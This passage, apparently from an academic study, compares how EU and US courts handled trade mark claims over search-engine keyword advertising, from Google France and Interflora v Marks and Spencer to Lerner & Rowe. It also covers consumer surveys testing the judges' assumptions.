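In *Google France*, the CJEU told national courts what to ask about an advertisement but gave them little guidance on how to answer. The judgment also dealt mainly with keywords identical to the mark. The CJEU decided four keyword cases between 23 and 25 March 2010. Savvides (2010) immediately asked, in *The last word on Google's AdWords and trade mark infringement*, whether there would be more, and several followed.

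*BergSpechte*, an Austrian case and the last of those four, extended the same question to keywords that are merely similar to a mark. *Portakabin*, a Dutch case decided in July 2010, concerned defences. The directive lets traders use someone else's mark honestly, for example to describe what their goods are for, but the CJEU held that advertisers generally can't rely on this if their advertisement leaves users unsure. Discussing the case in *Interflora v Marks and Spencer* (2014), the English Court of Appeal explained that such an advertisement is likely to make a significant part of the public see a link with the mark's owner. The advertiser also chose the keyword and how to present the advertisement, so it can hardly claim to have missed the ambiguity.

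*L'Oréal v eBay*, decided on 12 July 2011, extended the reasoning beyond search engines. L'Oréal objected to sales by eBay's users and to eBay's own keyword advertisements for the users' goods. eBay was an advertiser when it bought a brand name as a keyword, so it had to meet the *Google France* test. But it did not "use" the marks that appeared in its sellers' offers. The ruling, which IPKat's *L’Oréal v eBay Part II* (2011) reproduces in part, also made the hosting exemption more definite. A marketplace loses it by taking an active role, for example by promoting sellers' offers or optimising their presentation. However, CMS's *L'Oreal v eBay*, a law firm's note, immediately asked what "active" meant and whether giving sellers templates or formatting tools would count.

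National courts now had a common test. In *Interflora Inc & Anor v Marks and Spencer Plc & Anor* (2013), the High Court judge reviewed how courts in eight other EU countries had applied it in eighteen rulings between June 2010 and January 2013. The Austrian supreme court upheld an interim injunction because users would probably assume a link between the advertisers and the mark's owner. It thought the advertisers should have prevented this, perhaps with a disclaimer. Germany's Federal Court of Justice found no harm in two cases where the advertisement appeared in a clearly separate part of the page and did not mention the mark or its owner. In France, one of the rival advertisers in the Eurochallenges case lost because its advertisement was too vague, while a later advertiser won because its advertisement was clear enough. Dutch courts ruled sometimes for the advertiser and sometimes for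 the mark's owner.

Marks and Spencer's barrister argued that these cases showed a consensus that keyword advertising was generally legitimate, and Interflora's barrister disagreed. The judge accepted only that courts agreed it was not inherently objectionable. That seems right, and this agreement gave firms more certainty than they had in 2006. They could now safely assume that buying a rival's name as a keyword was not unlawful in itself. Whether a particular advertisement was lawful still depended on the wording, the page and the judge's view of what ordinary users understood.

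### Interflora v Marks and Spencer

The English case began with Google's announcement on 4 April 2008 that, a month later, it would stop blocking trade marks as keywords in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Less than two and a half hours after the email announcing the change arrived, a marketing manager at Marks and Spencer (M&S), which sells flowers online, wrote that colleagues were wondering "how we can nick traffic from the opposition cheaply". She named Interflora, a network of more than 1,600 British florists.

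M&S began a trial of the keyword "interflora" on 6 May 2008. According to figures in the High Court judgment, it spent £915 on the keyword in about two weeks and received 321 orders worth £11,435. Interflora complained by letter on 7 May and sued on 3 December. Its solicitors later said its advertising costs had risen by more than 3,000%.

In May 2009 the trial judge, Mr Justice Arnold, decided to refer ten questions to the CJEU. After *Google France* he withdrew six of them, the kind of saving Kaplow's account of precedent predicts. The CJEU answered the rest on 22 September 2011, in *Interflora v Marks & Spencer* (2011). It told the judge to consider whether users generally knew that M&S competed with Interflora's network and, if they didn't, whether the advertisement made this clear. Interflora's structure made the second point harder for M&S. Its florists trade under their own names,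 and it has had joint ventures with supermarkets, so a shopper might well suppose that M&S had joined the network.

The CJEU also recognised that keyword advertising could harm a mark's "investment function", meaning its owner's use of it to build a reputation and keep customers loyal. Fair competition that only makes the owner work harder does not harm this function. A competitor that offers a real alternative also generally does not take unfair advantage of a famous mark, as long as it does not sell imitations, damage the mark's reputation or distinctiveness, or harm its other functions. M&S's solicitors titled their note on the ruling *End game approaches for Interflora/Marks & Spencer AdWords battle*, but the trial was still nineteen months away.

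A dispute about evidence took up much of that time. The legal test depends on what an average internet user understands, and Interflora wanted to call shoppers found through surveys as witnesses. Arnold allowed this twice, but the Court of Appeal overruled him in November 2012 and again in 2013 because the evidence was not valuable enough to justify its cost. M&S could have surveyed its own customers but offered no such evidence. Arnold therefore had no direct evidence of what shoppers thought and had to put himself in the position of an average user.

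On 21 May 2013 Arnold found infringement. He had "no doubt" that most people who clicked on M&S's advertisements did so because M&S had won their custom, but he concluded that a significant proportion wrongly believed M&S belonged to the Interflora network. He relied partly on browsing data from a company called Hitwise, which showed that people who had searched for "interflora" and reached M&S's site were much more likely than its other visitors to go on to Interflora's site. He took this as a sign of confusion. In June he granted an injunction covering the whole EU.

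The Court of Appeal set the decision aside on 5 November 2014. The CJEU had said that an advertisement must enable users to tell where the goods come from. Arnold had read this as requiring the advertiser to prove that its advertisement did so, but the appeal judges held that the mark's owner must prove the opposite. They also rejected his use of "initial interest confusion", an American idea covering shoppers who are misled at first but realise the truth before they buy. People in the browsing data who searched for Interflora and later visited its site may have done so simply because they had wanted Interflora all along, and the analyst who prepared the figures had told the court that they could not be used to determine whether users were confused.

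The appeal judges considered deciding the case themselves, to save time and money, but they had not heard the witnesses or seen all the documents, so they ordered a retrial "with regret". The Grocer reported that the injunction stayed in force for a few more weeks. On 2 December 2014, in *Interflora Inc and Another v Marks and Spencer Plc and Another*, the High Court refused a new one for the period before the retrial, because any damage to M&S's business could not be undone. By then, M&S had spent about eighteen months under an injunction based on a flawed judgment.

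Ashfords' *Interflora v Marks & Spencer AdWords case goes to retrial*, another law firm's note, suggested that the winner might be known by 2016 but warned that it could take longer. The parties instead settled on confidential terms, according to Pinsent Masons' *Using big data in big litigation*, an account by Interflora's solicitors. Six years of litigation, including a reference to Luxembourg and three trips to the Court of Appeal, had not established whether M&S's advertisements were lawful. Galanter's account of settlement would predict this outcome, although here both parties were large companies with a strong interest in the law.

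The settlement also left a technical question unresolved. Google can show an advertisement for searches merely related to the chosen keyword, so a florist that buys "flower delivery" may appear when someone types "interflora". Advertisers can prevent this by listing "interflora" as a term to exclude, which Google calls negative matching. Arnold held that M&S used the mark if it failed to exclude the term. The Court of Appeal thought a judge could reach that conclusion, depending on the circumstances, and left the matter to the retrial that never took place. Google already offered negative matching when M&S began its trial in May 2008, but Interflora did not add the point to its claim until 2012.

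Google's page had changed as well. The High Court recorded that the label on advertisements changed from "Sponsored Links" to "Ads" in November 2010, changed back in mid-2011, and went through at least two more versions by the middle of 2012. Advertisements moved from the side of the page to the bottom. Results looked different on phones and increasingly depended on the user's browsing history. Arnold had to decide what users understood both in May 2008 and at the date of judgment, by which time more of them could tell advertisements from ordinary results. The test still applied after these changes because it concerns what users understand. But every redesign made some of the old evidence less useful, and new evidence was expensive to collect.

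### From search engines to marketplaces

The rule that an intermediary "uses" a mark only in its own commercial communication became harder to apply as marketplaces changed. In 2011, eBay mostly displayed other people's offers. Amazon sells its own stock alongside that of outside sellers, stores and delivers goods for many of them, and presents all the offers in much the same format.

The perfume company Coty sued Amazon in Germany over bottles that an outside seller had kept in an Amazon warehouse. In April 2020 the CJEU held that a company storing goods for a seller, without knowing that they infringe a trade mark, does not use the mark if it does not intend to sell the goods. The ruling was narrow because the German court had asked about storage, and it left the effect of Amazon's wider role in the sale unclear.

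The French designer Christian Louboutin raised that wider role in cases in Luxembourg and Belgium, after outside sellers had advertised red-soled shoes on Amazon without his consent. In December 2022 the CJEU held that a marketplace may itself be using a mark if a reasonably well-informed and observant user would connect the mark with the marketplace's own services, particularly if the user might think the marketplace was the seller. A uniform style of listing, the marketplace's logo on outside sellers' advertisements, and help with storage and delivery all support finding such a connection. National courts have to apply this test to the facts.

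In *Louboutin*, the Court of Justice kept the language of *Google France* about a firm's own commercial communication, but made the user's impression central to deciding whose communication it is. This sensible adjustment needed no new trade mark statute, but it came more than eleven years after *L'Oréal v eBay*, when Amazon's mixed model was long established. The EU's legislators had adopted a similar idea two months earlier, in the Digital Services Act of October 2022. Under the Act, marketplaces lose the hosting exemption from consumer-law claims where an average consumer would believe that the marketplace itself was supplying the product. The Act otherwise largely preserves the old exemption, including the distinction between neutral and active intermediaries.

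The CJEU's rule for advertisers has stayed essentially the same since September 2011. They may buy a rival's mark as a keyword if the advertisement makes it reasonably clear that they are not the rival. An intermediary's liability depends increasingly on how far it appears to speak or sell on its own behalf, a question that has since come up in German disputes over AI search.

### How the European record scores

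The dates support Dickinson on the law's capacity to adapt. Judges drew a usable rule from general words written before commercial search engines existed, and the rule outlasted several redesigns of the product. On speed, the dates favor Marchant. The earliest rulings came quickly but took a view of search engines that the CJEU later rejected, and a quick first ruling is of little use if it is wrong.

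Keyword advertising was also easier for courts to keep up with because Google kept selling essentially the same thing throughout, the right to appear beside a chosen search. If Google had abandoned the practice in 2008, the CJEU's answer would have come two years too late for the advertisers who had wanted it.

Times in the table run from the date of the lawsuit where that is known. The Vuitton column starts in October 2003, when news of the suit appeared.

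| Measure | Louis Vuitton v Google and the EU doctrine | Interflora v Marks and Spencer |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a first ruling | About 16 months, to the Paris judgment of February 2005. The CJEU later rejected its view of trade mark use. | About four and a half years, to the finding of infringement in May 2013. The Court of Appeal set it aside. |
| Time to a first binding appellate ruling | Nearly six and a half years, to the CJEU's answer of March 2010. | Two years and nine months to the CJEU's answer; five years and eleven months to the Court of Appeal's ruling on the burden of proof. |
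| Time to settled doctrine | Nearly eight years for advertisers, to September 2011. For marketplaces, the CJEU was still revising the test in December 2022. | The Court of Appeal settled the burden of proof for England in November 2014. The effect of not excluding a rival's name remained open. |
| Fit with the technology on arrival | Good for the test of whether users can tell who is advertising. Weaker for the assumption that owners appear near the top of the free results. | The test still fitted, but Google had changed its labels, layout and matching tools, so the judge needed evidence covering five years. |

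## Keyword advertising in the American courts

The American litigation began in 1999, four years before the first French judgment against Google, and by the end of 2024 no ruling on keyword advertising bound the whole country. Judges disagreed on two questions, and a trademark owner has to win on both. The first was whether a business "uses" a trademark in commerce when it buys or sells the mark as a keyword, since shoppers never see the transaction. The second was how to tell whether the resulting advertisement is likely to confuse anyone.

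### Playboy and initial interest confusion

Playboy sued two search engines, Netscape and Excite, in 1999. Both showed banner advertisements beside their search results and required adult-entertainment companies to tie them to a list of more than 400 terms that included "playboy" and "playmate". Someone looking for Playboy's site therefore saw explicit banners for its competitors, which often had a button marked "click here" and no company name.

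Playboy lost at first, when a district judge refused a preliminary injunction in 1999 and a federal court ruled for the search engines in September 2000, as Out-Law's *Playboy and Netscape settle trade mark advertising case* recounts. Other trial courts had found no "use in commerce" in similar disputes. *Back to the Future* (2004), a bulletin from the law firm K&L Gates, observed that keyword advertising had appeared to have the courts' approval.

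That changed in January 2004, when the Ninth Circuit decided *Playboy Enterprises, Inc. v. Netscape Communications Corp*, the first federal appellate ruling on the practice. The court held that the case should not have ended on summary judgment, which allows a judge to decide without a trial when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. It relied on "initial interest confusion", the theory that misleading shoppers at first is enough for infringement, even if they realise their mistake before buying. The English Court of Appeal later rejected this theory in *Interflora*.

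The Ninth Circuit had applied this idea to the internet in 1999, in *Brookfield*, a dispute over the name MovieBuff, and had explained it with a hypothetical billboard. A video shop at Exit 7 puts up a sign saying that its rival, which is really at Exit 8, is at Exit 7. Drivers leave at Exit 7, can't find the rival, and rent from the shop that put up the sign. They know whose shop they are in when they pay, but the shop got them there by misleading them.

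Playboy's case fitted the theory because so many of the banners were unlabelled, and Playboy had a survey suggesting that many users thought Playboy was responsible for them. Judge Marsha Berzon wrote separately that the theory should apply only to unlabelled advertisements. She imagined a shopper in Macy's heading for the Calvin Klein section who stops at a prominent display of the store's own brand. Macy's has diverted the shopper, but nobody would say that it had infringed Calvin Klein's trademark.

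The ruling did little to guide advertisers. WilmerHale, another law firm, expected continuing doubt in *Keyword Buys of Trademarks*, and Robins (2004) counted four recent decisions with starkly different results in *The Keys to Keyword Advertising*. Excite had already gone out of business by the time Playboy and the search engines settled. Because of the settlement, no court ever decided whether the banners had infringed Playboy's trademarks.

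### Whether a keyword is a "use in commerce"

The Lanham Act defines "commerce" as everything that Congress has the power to regulate, which easily covers the sale of advertising. But it defines "use in commerce" more narrowly, as placing a mark on goods or packaging, or using or displaying it in the sale or advertising of services, and a hidden keyword fits that description poorly.

The first appeals court to examine the point closely did so in a case about pop-up advertisements. WhenU gave away a program that tracked which sites its users visited and showed them related advertisements. A user who visited the website of 1-800 Contacts, a contact lens seller, might see a pop-up for its competitor Vision Direct. The dispute began in 2002, according to doc.surf's *1-800 Contacts v. WhenU.com*, and a New York district judge granted an injunction against WhenU, although two district courts elsewhere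 had already ruled in WhenU's favour.

In *1-800 Contacts, Inc. v. WhenU.com, Inc.* (2005), the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, reversed the injunction and ordered the trademark claims dismissed. WhenU had put the lens seller's web address in a scrambled directory that users could not read, and its pop-ups opened in separate windows under WhenU's own name. The judges compared a company's internal use of a trademark to a person's private thoughts about it. They noted that WhenU, unlike some competitors, did not let advertisers buy particular words. After hearing argument on 5 April 2004, the court took nearly fifteen months to decide, ruling on 27 June 2005.

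Several district judges in New York read the case broadly and dismissed keyword suits, though they could have distinguished it because Google did sell particular words. District courts in five other circuits held that a keyword was a use in commerce. In 2006, a company whose name a rival had bought as a keyword could have its suit heard in New Jersey but would probably have it dismissed at the outset in Manhattan, even though the same advertisement appeared in both places.

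Rescuecom, a computer-repair franchise, brought the case that ended this split. It sued Google in 2004 because Google's software had recommended "Rescuecom" as a keyword to Rescuecom's competitors. A district judge dismissed the suit in 2006. The Second Circuit reversed the dismissal on 3 April 2009, exactly a year after hearing argument (Moskin, 2009, *The Unseemly Web of Keyword Advertising*).

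The appeals judges held that Google used the mark by displaying it, offering it and selling it to advertisers. They rejected the idea that a use is exempt just because it happens inside a computer program. Otherwise, a search engine could secretly sell a company's rivals the top place in the ordinary results for that company's name without violating trademark law.

In a long appendix that they labelled non-binding, the judges argued that the narrower definition was never meant to apply to infringement. It covers only "bona fide" use, so applying it to infringers would exempt the dishonest ones and leave only the honest ones liable. The judges suggested that Congress clear up the ambiguity, but courts were still interpreting the same words fifteen years later.

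Rescuecom had won only the right to try to prove confusion, and it had not done so when it and Google agreed to drop the case in March 2010. The Congressional Research Service reported speculation that Rescuecom gave up because of the cost and because of a conflict with another lawsuit. Best Buy was suing it for buying the keyword "geek squad", the name of Best Buy's repair service, so every argument that helped Rescuecom against Google hurt it against Best Buy.

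### Why so few cases reached an answer

After about five years of heavy litigation, the few rulings on confusion that the Congressional Research Service found in March 2010 had reached different conclusions. A Virginia judge, sitting without a jury, held that the insurer GEICO had not shown that Google's use of its name as a keyword caused confusion, but that advertisements with "GEICO" in their text probably did. A Pennsylvania judge held in 2007 that an advertiser could not confuse anyone merely by appearing as a separate link on the results page. In 2008 a California judge accepted that an advertiser could infringe by attracting people who were confused at first, even if they soon realized where they were and were content to stay. In 2009 the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac lost one of the few jury trials, and the court did not find its expert witness credible.

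The dispute over "use" was one reason for the shortage. While judges in New York were wrongly dismissing suits on that ground, they had no reason to hear evidence about shoppers. Elsewhere, a trademark owner who survived a motion to dismiss faced a much more expensive stage, in which each side gathers evidence from the other.

That expense encourages settlement. *Rescuecom* made early dismissal harder, so the Congressional Research Service expected more cases to settle. Google had particularly strong reasons to avoid a final ruling, since most of its income came from search advertising. Eric Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Tells Trademark Owners to Stop Suing Over Competitive Keyword Ads* reports that Google faced more than two dozen suits over keyword sales. Goldman, a law professor, has followed these cases for two decades and supported WhenU's side in 2005.

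### From diversion to confusion

The case that did most to settle the test for confusion moved much faster. Network Automation and Advanced Systems Concepts sold competing programs for scheduling jobs on business computers. Network Automation bought its rival's product name, ActiveBatch, as a keyword on Google and Bing. Advanced Systems claimed infringement on 22 February 2010 and had won a preliminary injunction by 30 April, less than ten weeks later.

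The district judge had put most weight on three factors that lawyers called the "Internet troika": how similar the marks were, how closely related the products were, and whether both companies marketed them online. These came from *Brookfield*, where they had helped the court decide whether people would confuse two similar web addresses. They were almost useless in keyword cases, because any company that buys a direct competitor's name as a keyword will satisfy all three, whether its advertisement is misleading or clear.

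On 8 March 2011, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction in *Network Automation, Inc. v. Advanced Systems Concepts, Inc.* It adopted Judge Berzon's distinction and required the trademark owner to show "likely confusion, not mere diversion". Tempting shoppers away with a clearly labelled alternative is therefore lawful competition. Trademark owners could still argue initial interest confusion, but they could no longer win by showing only that a rival had attracted their customers.

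The judges picked out four factors as the most relevant to keyword advertising:

1. The strength of the mark. Someone who types a distinctive name is probably looking for one product, and may be more easily misled than someone who types a general description.
2. Evidence that people have actually been confused.
3. The type of goods and the care that buyers take. A licence for Network's software typically cost between $995 and $10,995, and a business spending that much is likely to check whose product it is.
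4. The labelling and appearance of the advertisement and of the results page around it. The district judge had found Network's wording unclear but had ignored the separate boxes in which Google and Bing placed sponsored links.

The district judge had also assumed that internet users take little care, a view that went back to *Brookfield*. The appeals judges said this might have been accurate in 1999 but was probably no longer true in many contexts. The assumption had lasted after conditions changed because it was in precedents that a busy judge could cite without asking for new evidence. *Brookfield* had also dealt with metatags, hidden words in a web page that early search engines read but that Google no longer relied on by 2011.

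Network did not dispute that buying a keyword was a use in commerce, so neither side argued against it. The Ninth Circuit agreed with *Rescuecom* on the point in a single paragraph, which became binding precedent in the western states.

### Counting confused customers

Later appeals were mostly about how much evidence of confusion a trademark owner needs. The language-software company Rosetta Stone sued Google in 2009. A Virginia district judge ruled for Google on summary judgment and disregarded the testimony of five confused customers, because there had been more than 100,000 opportunities for confusion over six years. The Fourth Circuit revived the main claims in 2012. The Ninth Circuit explained in *Lerner & Rowe PC v. Brown Engstrand & Shely LLC* (2024) that five witnesses might not have been enough by themselves, but Rosetta Stone also had 262 customer complaints, a survey and Google's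 internal studies. Google's trademark lawyers had also been unable to distinguish between the links at issue.

A jury might have found all this persuasive, but Rosetta Stone settled before one could hear it. Goldman writes in *More Evidence Why Keyword Advertising Litigation Is Waning* that the settlement brought Google closer to having keyword advertising accepted as lawful. The settlement produced no appellate holding that Google's practice was lawful.

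In 2013, the Tenth Circuit used a simpler measure of initial interest confusion in a suit that 1-800 Contacts had brought against a competitor, Lens.com, in 2007. The judges reasoned that an advertisement can't divert people who don't click on it, so the share of users who click is the largest share who could be confused in this way. About 1.5% of users clicked on Lens.com's own advertisements. The measure needs no survey, and the advertiser usually has the figure already.

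The trend was not quite uniform. In *Adler v. McNeil* (2021), the Fifth Circuit revived a suit that a Texas injury lawyer had brought in 2019 against a business that bought his name as a keyword. Adler alleged that the advertisements had generic wording and that tapping one on a phone called a centre that answered with an equally generic greeting. An injured person who had searched for Adler might well have thought they had reached him. Taking the allegations as true, the judges held that the advertisements could cause initial interest confusion. Goldman disliked the ruling, but it is consistent with *Network Automation*, which protects advertisements only if people can tell that they are being offered an alternative.

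Two more appellate rulings came in October 2024. On 8 October the Second Circuit ruled against 1-800 Contacts in *1-800 Contacts v. JAND*. The company had sued JAND, which trades as the glasses company Warby Parker, in 2021 over its keyword advertising. The advertisement offered 15% off a first order of contact lenses, linked to a Warby Parker address and did not use the plaintiff's marks. The case ended on the pleadings, the two sides' written claims and answers, before either had to collect evidence. The lawyer Matthew Hartzler calls this an outlier, because courts had decided most of the leading keyword cases at summary judgment or later.

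1-800 Contacts had now spent more than twenty years on three such cases and lost the central point on appeal each time. It did better out of court, where it settled with more than a dozen rival lens sellers between 2004 and 2013. The rivals agreed not to advertise on searches for its name. The Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, ruled in 2018 that the agreements unlawfully restricted competition, but the Second Circuit overturned that decision in 2021. This fits Galanter's account of frequent litigants fairly well. The company failed to get the precedents it wanted, but for years its settlements restricted competitors more tightly than the courts would have.

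### How 236 phone calls decided a case

*Lerner & Rowe* was decided two weeks after the Warby Parker ruling and has unusually good figures. Lerner & Rowe, a large Arizona injury law firm, had spent over $100 million promoting itself. On 8 September 2021 it sued a smaller rival, the Accident Law Group, which had bought the name "Lerner & Rowe" as a keyword from 2015 until 2021. The Accident Law Group's advertisements never mentioned Lerner & Rowe. Lerner & Rowe had itself bought competitors' names in other contexts.

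Google's records showed that people who searched for "Lerner & Rowe" between 2017 and 2021 saw the smaller firm's advertisements 109,322 times and clicked on them 7,452 times (6.82%). The smaller firm's staff asked callers how they had found its number, and 236 callers mentioned Lerner & Rowe. The call log included the entry "Google. Thought we were L&R". Some callers weren't confused, because Lerner & Rowe had referred them, but the judges counted all 236 as confused.

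In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit had treated two confused customers as evidence that a jury could consider, because nobody knew how many others there might be. Here the judges could calculate a rate of 0.216% (236 out of 109,322), and they held that no reasonable jury could consider this more than trivial. Lerner & Rowe had no survey to counter this figure, whereas its rival had one that put confusion between 0% and 3%. The other main factors, except the strength of the mark, also favoured the rival, and on 22 October 2024 the judges affirmed summary judgment against the firm.

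The judges wrote that they could see "the entire iceberg", but the 236 calls leave out anyone who clicked by mistake and left, or who hired the smaller firm without mentioning the larger one. Dividing the calls by clicks instead of displays gives about 3.2%. Even if every click had been a mistake, the rate would have been under 7% of displays. The judges cited a leading treatise that says survey results below 10% can be evidence against confusion, so they would probably have reached the same result by any of these methods.

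Borrowing that 10% figure is still a problem because it was designed for surveys, and click rates will nearly always fall below it. Every survey participant is asked the question, while Google counts a display even if the user never looks at the advertisement. Goldman was pleased with the outcome but noticed that the formulas would always favour the advertiser. He also objected to how much the judges assumed about ordinary users without evidence.

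Lerner & Rowe submitted 28 screenshots of search results, but the courts considered only three, because the firm had taken the other 25 after its rival stopped buying the keyword in May 2021. When the judges approved of the way Google labelled its advertisements, in late 2024, they were therefore relying on three screenshots that were at least three years old.

### Judge Desai and the old question

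Judge Roopali Desai agreed with the result in *Lerner & Rowe* but urged a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges to reconsider whether buying a keyword is a "use in commerce" at all. The three-judge panel could not do so itself because it had to follow *Network Automation*.

Desai mainly argued that *Network Automation* had relied on a case about a different kind of defendant. That case, *Rescuecom*, held that Google displays trademarks to advertisers when it sells them as keywords, whereas an advertiser only bids on a word and then displays its own name. She also distinguished the metatag cases, in which a company at least attached a rival's name to something by putting it in the code of its own website. She doubted that the usual confusion factors were worth applying, since sponsored links had become so familiar that trademark owners could hardly ever win.

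If other judges accepted Desai's view, advertisers could end these suits at the start, without surveys or call logs. Hartzler thought it could take quite a while for other judges to accept it. Her view would also leave gaps. A company could buy a rival's name and run a deliberately vague advertisement, as Adler alleged, and the rival would need another legal claim. Goldman had long favoured a ruling that advertisers make no "use" of the mark, but he worried that Desai's distinction might encourage trademark owners to start suing Google again.

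Her position is almost the reverse of the CJEU's in *Google France*, since she would hold that Google may be using the mark but the advertiser is not. Both are reasonable readings of statutes that legislators wrote without search engines in mind. This suggests that broad old wording can leave a basic question open even after 25 years of litigation.

### Many courts and a single interpreter

The American and European courts reached their main answers at about the same time. *Rescuecom* came eleven months before *Google France*, and *Network Automation* came six months before the CJEU's ruling in *Interflora*. But the American disputes had started earlier, and each American ruling covered only part of the country. In 2006, a business advertising across the United States had to consider the law wherever a trademark owner might sue it, while a business advertising across the EU after March 2010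 at least had a single test to apply.

Having several appeals courts did limit the damage from mistakes. The New York courts' narrow reading of "use" never bound courts in the rest of the country, and contrary rulings elsewhere gave the Second Circuit a reason to reconsider it. Courts could also borrow each other's methods. The Ninth Circuit cited the Tenth Circuit's use of click rates, though only eleven years later.

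Kaplow predicted that appellate rulings would make later disputes cheaper, but this was only partly true. By 2024, Lerner & Rowe and its rival no longer had to argue about which test applied, but they still spent more than three years arguing over how it applied to them. Goldman warned that a trademark owner with a weak case could use the cost of gathering evidence to make a competitor give up. Keyword campaigns often earn less than it would cost to win the lawsuit.

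The table counts from the filing of each suit. Its first column follows the doctrine as a whole from Playboy's suit in 1999.

| Measure | American doctrine since *Playboy* | *Rescuecom v. Google* | *Lerner & Rowe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a first ruling | Less than a year, to the refusal of an injunction in 1999. | About two years, to the dismissal in 2006. The Second Circuit reversed it. | Twenty months, to the district court's ruling of May 2023. |
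| Time to a first binding appellate ruling | About five years, to January 2004, in the Ninth Circuit only. | More than four years, to April 2009, in the Second Circuit only. | Three years and one month, to October 2024, in the Ninth Circuit only. |
| Time to settled doctrine | About ten years for "use in commerce", though Desai would reopen it. Confusion has no clear date: the main test dates from 2011, and appeals courts were still working out what evidence it required in 2024. | The case settled the dispute over "use" between the circuits but ended without a ruling on confusion. | The ruling applied the 2011 test and made it harder for trademark owners to satisfy. |
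| Fit with the technology on arrival | Poor in 2004, when the ruling concerned unlabelled banners on a search engine that had closed. Good in 2011, for labelled text advertisements. | Good, because Google was still selling trademarks as keywords. | The test still fitted, but the screenshots were more than three years old. |

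## Testing the judges' assumptions: consumer surveys and a natural experiment

Nearly every keyword ruling depended on a belief about what shoppers want when they type a brand name, or about whether they can tell an advertisement from an ordinary search result. Schauer's argument implies that early rulings would get these beliefs wrong. Academic researchers have since tested several of them, and the judges' record is mixed.

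### The rules Google made

While the courts disagreed, advertisers mostly followed Google's rules. At first Google sold trademarks as keywords in the United States but removed an advertisement if the trademark's owner complained. In 2004 it stopped acting on complaints about keywords. Franklyn and Hyman (2013), in *Trademarks as Search Engine Keywords*, cite an internal Google document that put trademarks at 7% of its keyword revenue that year.

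Google had separate rules for the text of an advertisement. Until 2009, an American trademark owner could have its mark removed from other firms' ad text. Google then began to let resellers, information sites and sellers of compatible parts use the mark in their text, and it expected looser text rules to bring in at least $100 million a year.

Google stopped blocking trademarks as keywords in the United Kingdom and Ireland in 2008 and in continental Europe in September 2010. A trademark owner could still complain about a particular advertisement, and Google would remove it if the keyword and the wording together were confusing about who was selling the goods. Google's staff were in effect applying a version of the CJEU's test.

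In 2013, Microsoft's Bing and its partner Yahoo still barred advertisers in France and three other European countries from buying competitors' trademarks as keywords. A hotel in Paris could therefore buy a rival's name on Google but not on Bing. Advertisers could quickly get fairly clear answers from these policies about which keywords a search engine would sell them, but a court could still hold them liable for buying those keywords.

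### What shoppers wanted and what they noticed

Franklyn and Hyman, two American law professors, identified six subjects on which judges had relied on "armchair empiricism":

1. What people are looking for when they type a trademark.
2. What a firm intends when it buys or sells one as a keyword.
3. Whether people understand the layout and labels of the results page.
4. Whether it matters that the trademark appears in the advertisement's text.
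5. How often advertisements divert people.
6. How often advertisements confuse them.

They gathered evidence on these points in three online surveys, of 1,002 people in May 2010, 1,003 that autumn and 1,003 in February 2012.

In *Network Automation*, the Ninth Circuit presumed that people who typed "ActiveBatch" wanted that product and not a type of product. In the third survey, 65% of people said that when they typed a brand name they were looking only for that brand, while 34% were also looking for similar brands. In the first survey, which asked what people usually wanted, only 47% chose information about the brand alone. The judges' presumption was therefore right for roughly half to two-thirds of shoppers. Franklyn and Hyman's summary, that most consumers are open to competing products, is hard to reconcile with the 65%. But the large minority with wider interests weakens the second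 assumption, made by some judges, that buying a rival's name proves bad intent. The buyer may have wanted to reach people who were comparing brands.

The judges' assumption about the results page has less support. In *Network Automation*, the court gave weight to the separate, labelled boxes in which search engines put advertisements. Franklyn and Hyman showed people a page of Google results for "Mercedes" and asked who had paid for what. Only 46% recognised the advertisements at the top as paid links, and 38% recognised those on the right. 16% correctly classified both of these sections and the ordinary results.

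One of the possible answers, that "Google's special marketing team" had selected the links, was invented to catch people who were guessing. Between 11% and 17% chose it. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2012), in *Empirical study on trademarks as keywords*, objected that a reasonable person might well think Google's marketing staff chose the advertisements, and might understand that Google hoped to be paid. Franklyn and Hyman then asked the question again, adding that the listed companies did not pay. Between 13% and 19% still chose the invented answer, which largely answers Tushnet's objection.

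Their question about labels is less convincing. In February 2012, 55% of people said they had recently seen the label "Sponsored Links", which Google had dropped more than a year earlier, and 33% remembered "Commercial Ads", which had never existed. Tushnet (2013) pointed out in her conference notes, *Stefan Bechtold, ETH-Zurich*, that people often misremember a word as its synonym, so someone who names the wrong label may still understand that the link is an advertisement. Misremembering is a weaker explanation for the 22% who had noticed no label at all.

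A shopper can, however, mistake an advertisement for an ordinary result without being confused about who is behind the goods. The third survey asked why advertisements for Infiniti, BMW and a dealer called "Gorgeous Luxury Vehicles" had appeared in a search for Mercedes. Between 10% and 14% of respondents thought Mercedes had authorised them. American courts usually find figures of 10% to 15% unpersuasive, and the true figure may be lower because, as Tushnet noted, the survey included no advertisement plainly unrelated to Mercedes. Nobody knows how many people would have given the same answer about any link. The courts that came to protect clearly worded keyword advertisements therefore probably reached the right result, though they overestimated how well people read the page.

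The answers about these three advertisements also cast some doubt on the importance of a trademark appearing in the text. Only Infiniti's advertisement mentioned Mercedes, inviting readers to compare the two. Of the people who said they would or might click on it, 22% said this was because they expected to find information about Mercedes, compared with 37% for Gorgeous Luxury Vehicles. Vague wording seems to have raised more false expectations than the rival's name did, which supports the CJEU's concern with vague advertisements. But this was one search for one expensive product, and Google's own research in 2004 found very high confusion when a trademark appeared in an advertisement's title or text.

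As for diversion, Franklyn and Hyman made a rough estimate of how often an advertisement takes away someone who really wanted to go elsewhere. They assumed that 45% of people have a fixed goal, that 40% would click on a competitor's advertisement, and that 25% of those who click would stay on the competitor's site:

45% × 40% × 25% = 4.5%

The calculation treats the three figures as independent. Someone set on a Mercedes is probably less likely than other people to click on a BMW advertisement or stay at BMW's site, and the 40% includes people who answered only "maybe". The real share is therefore probably lower.

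### Who bought the keywords

In the lawsuits, the buyer of the keyword was nearly always a direct competitor. To find out how typical that was, the same two researchers searched for about 2,500 well-known trademarks on Google, Bing and Yahoo in late 2010, and research fellows checked who had placed the first five paid links for each search. *Trademarks as Search-Engine Keywords* (Hyman and Franklyn, 2014) gives the full results, which cover 2,462 trademarks and 18,733 paid links.

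Firms that sold only competing products accounted for 6.2% of the links. The trademark owners accounted for 13.2% of all links and 31% of those in the top position. Shops that sold the brand alongside others were the largest group, at 26.6%, followed by sites such as eBay and price-comparison services, at 24.3%. For 79% of the trademarks, the researchers found no advertisement from a firm that sold only competing products.

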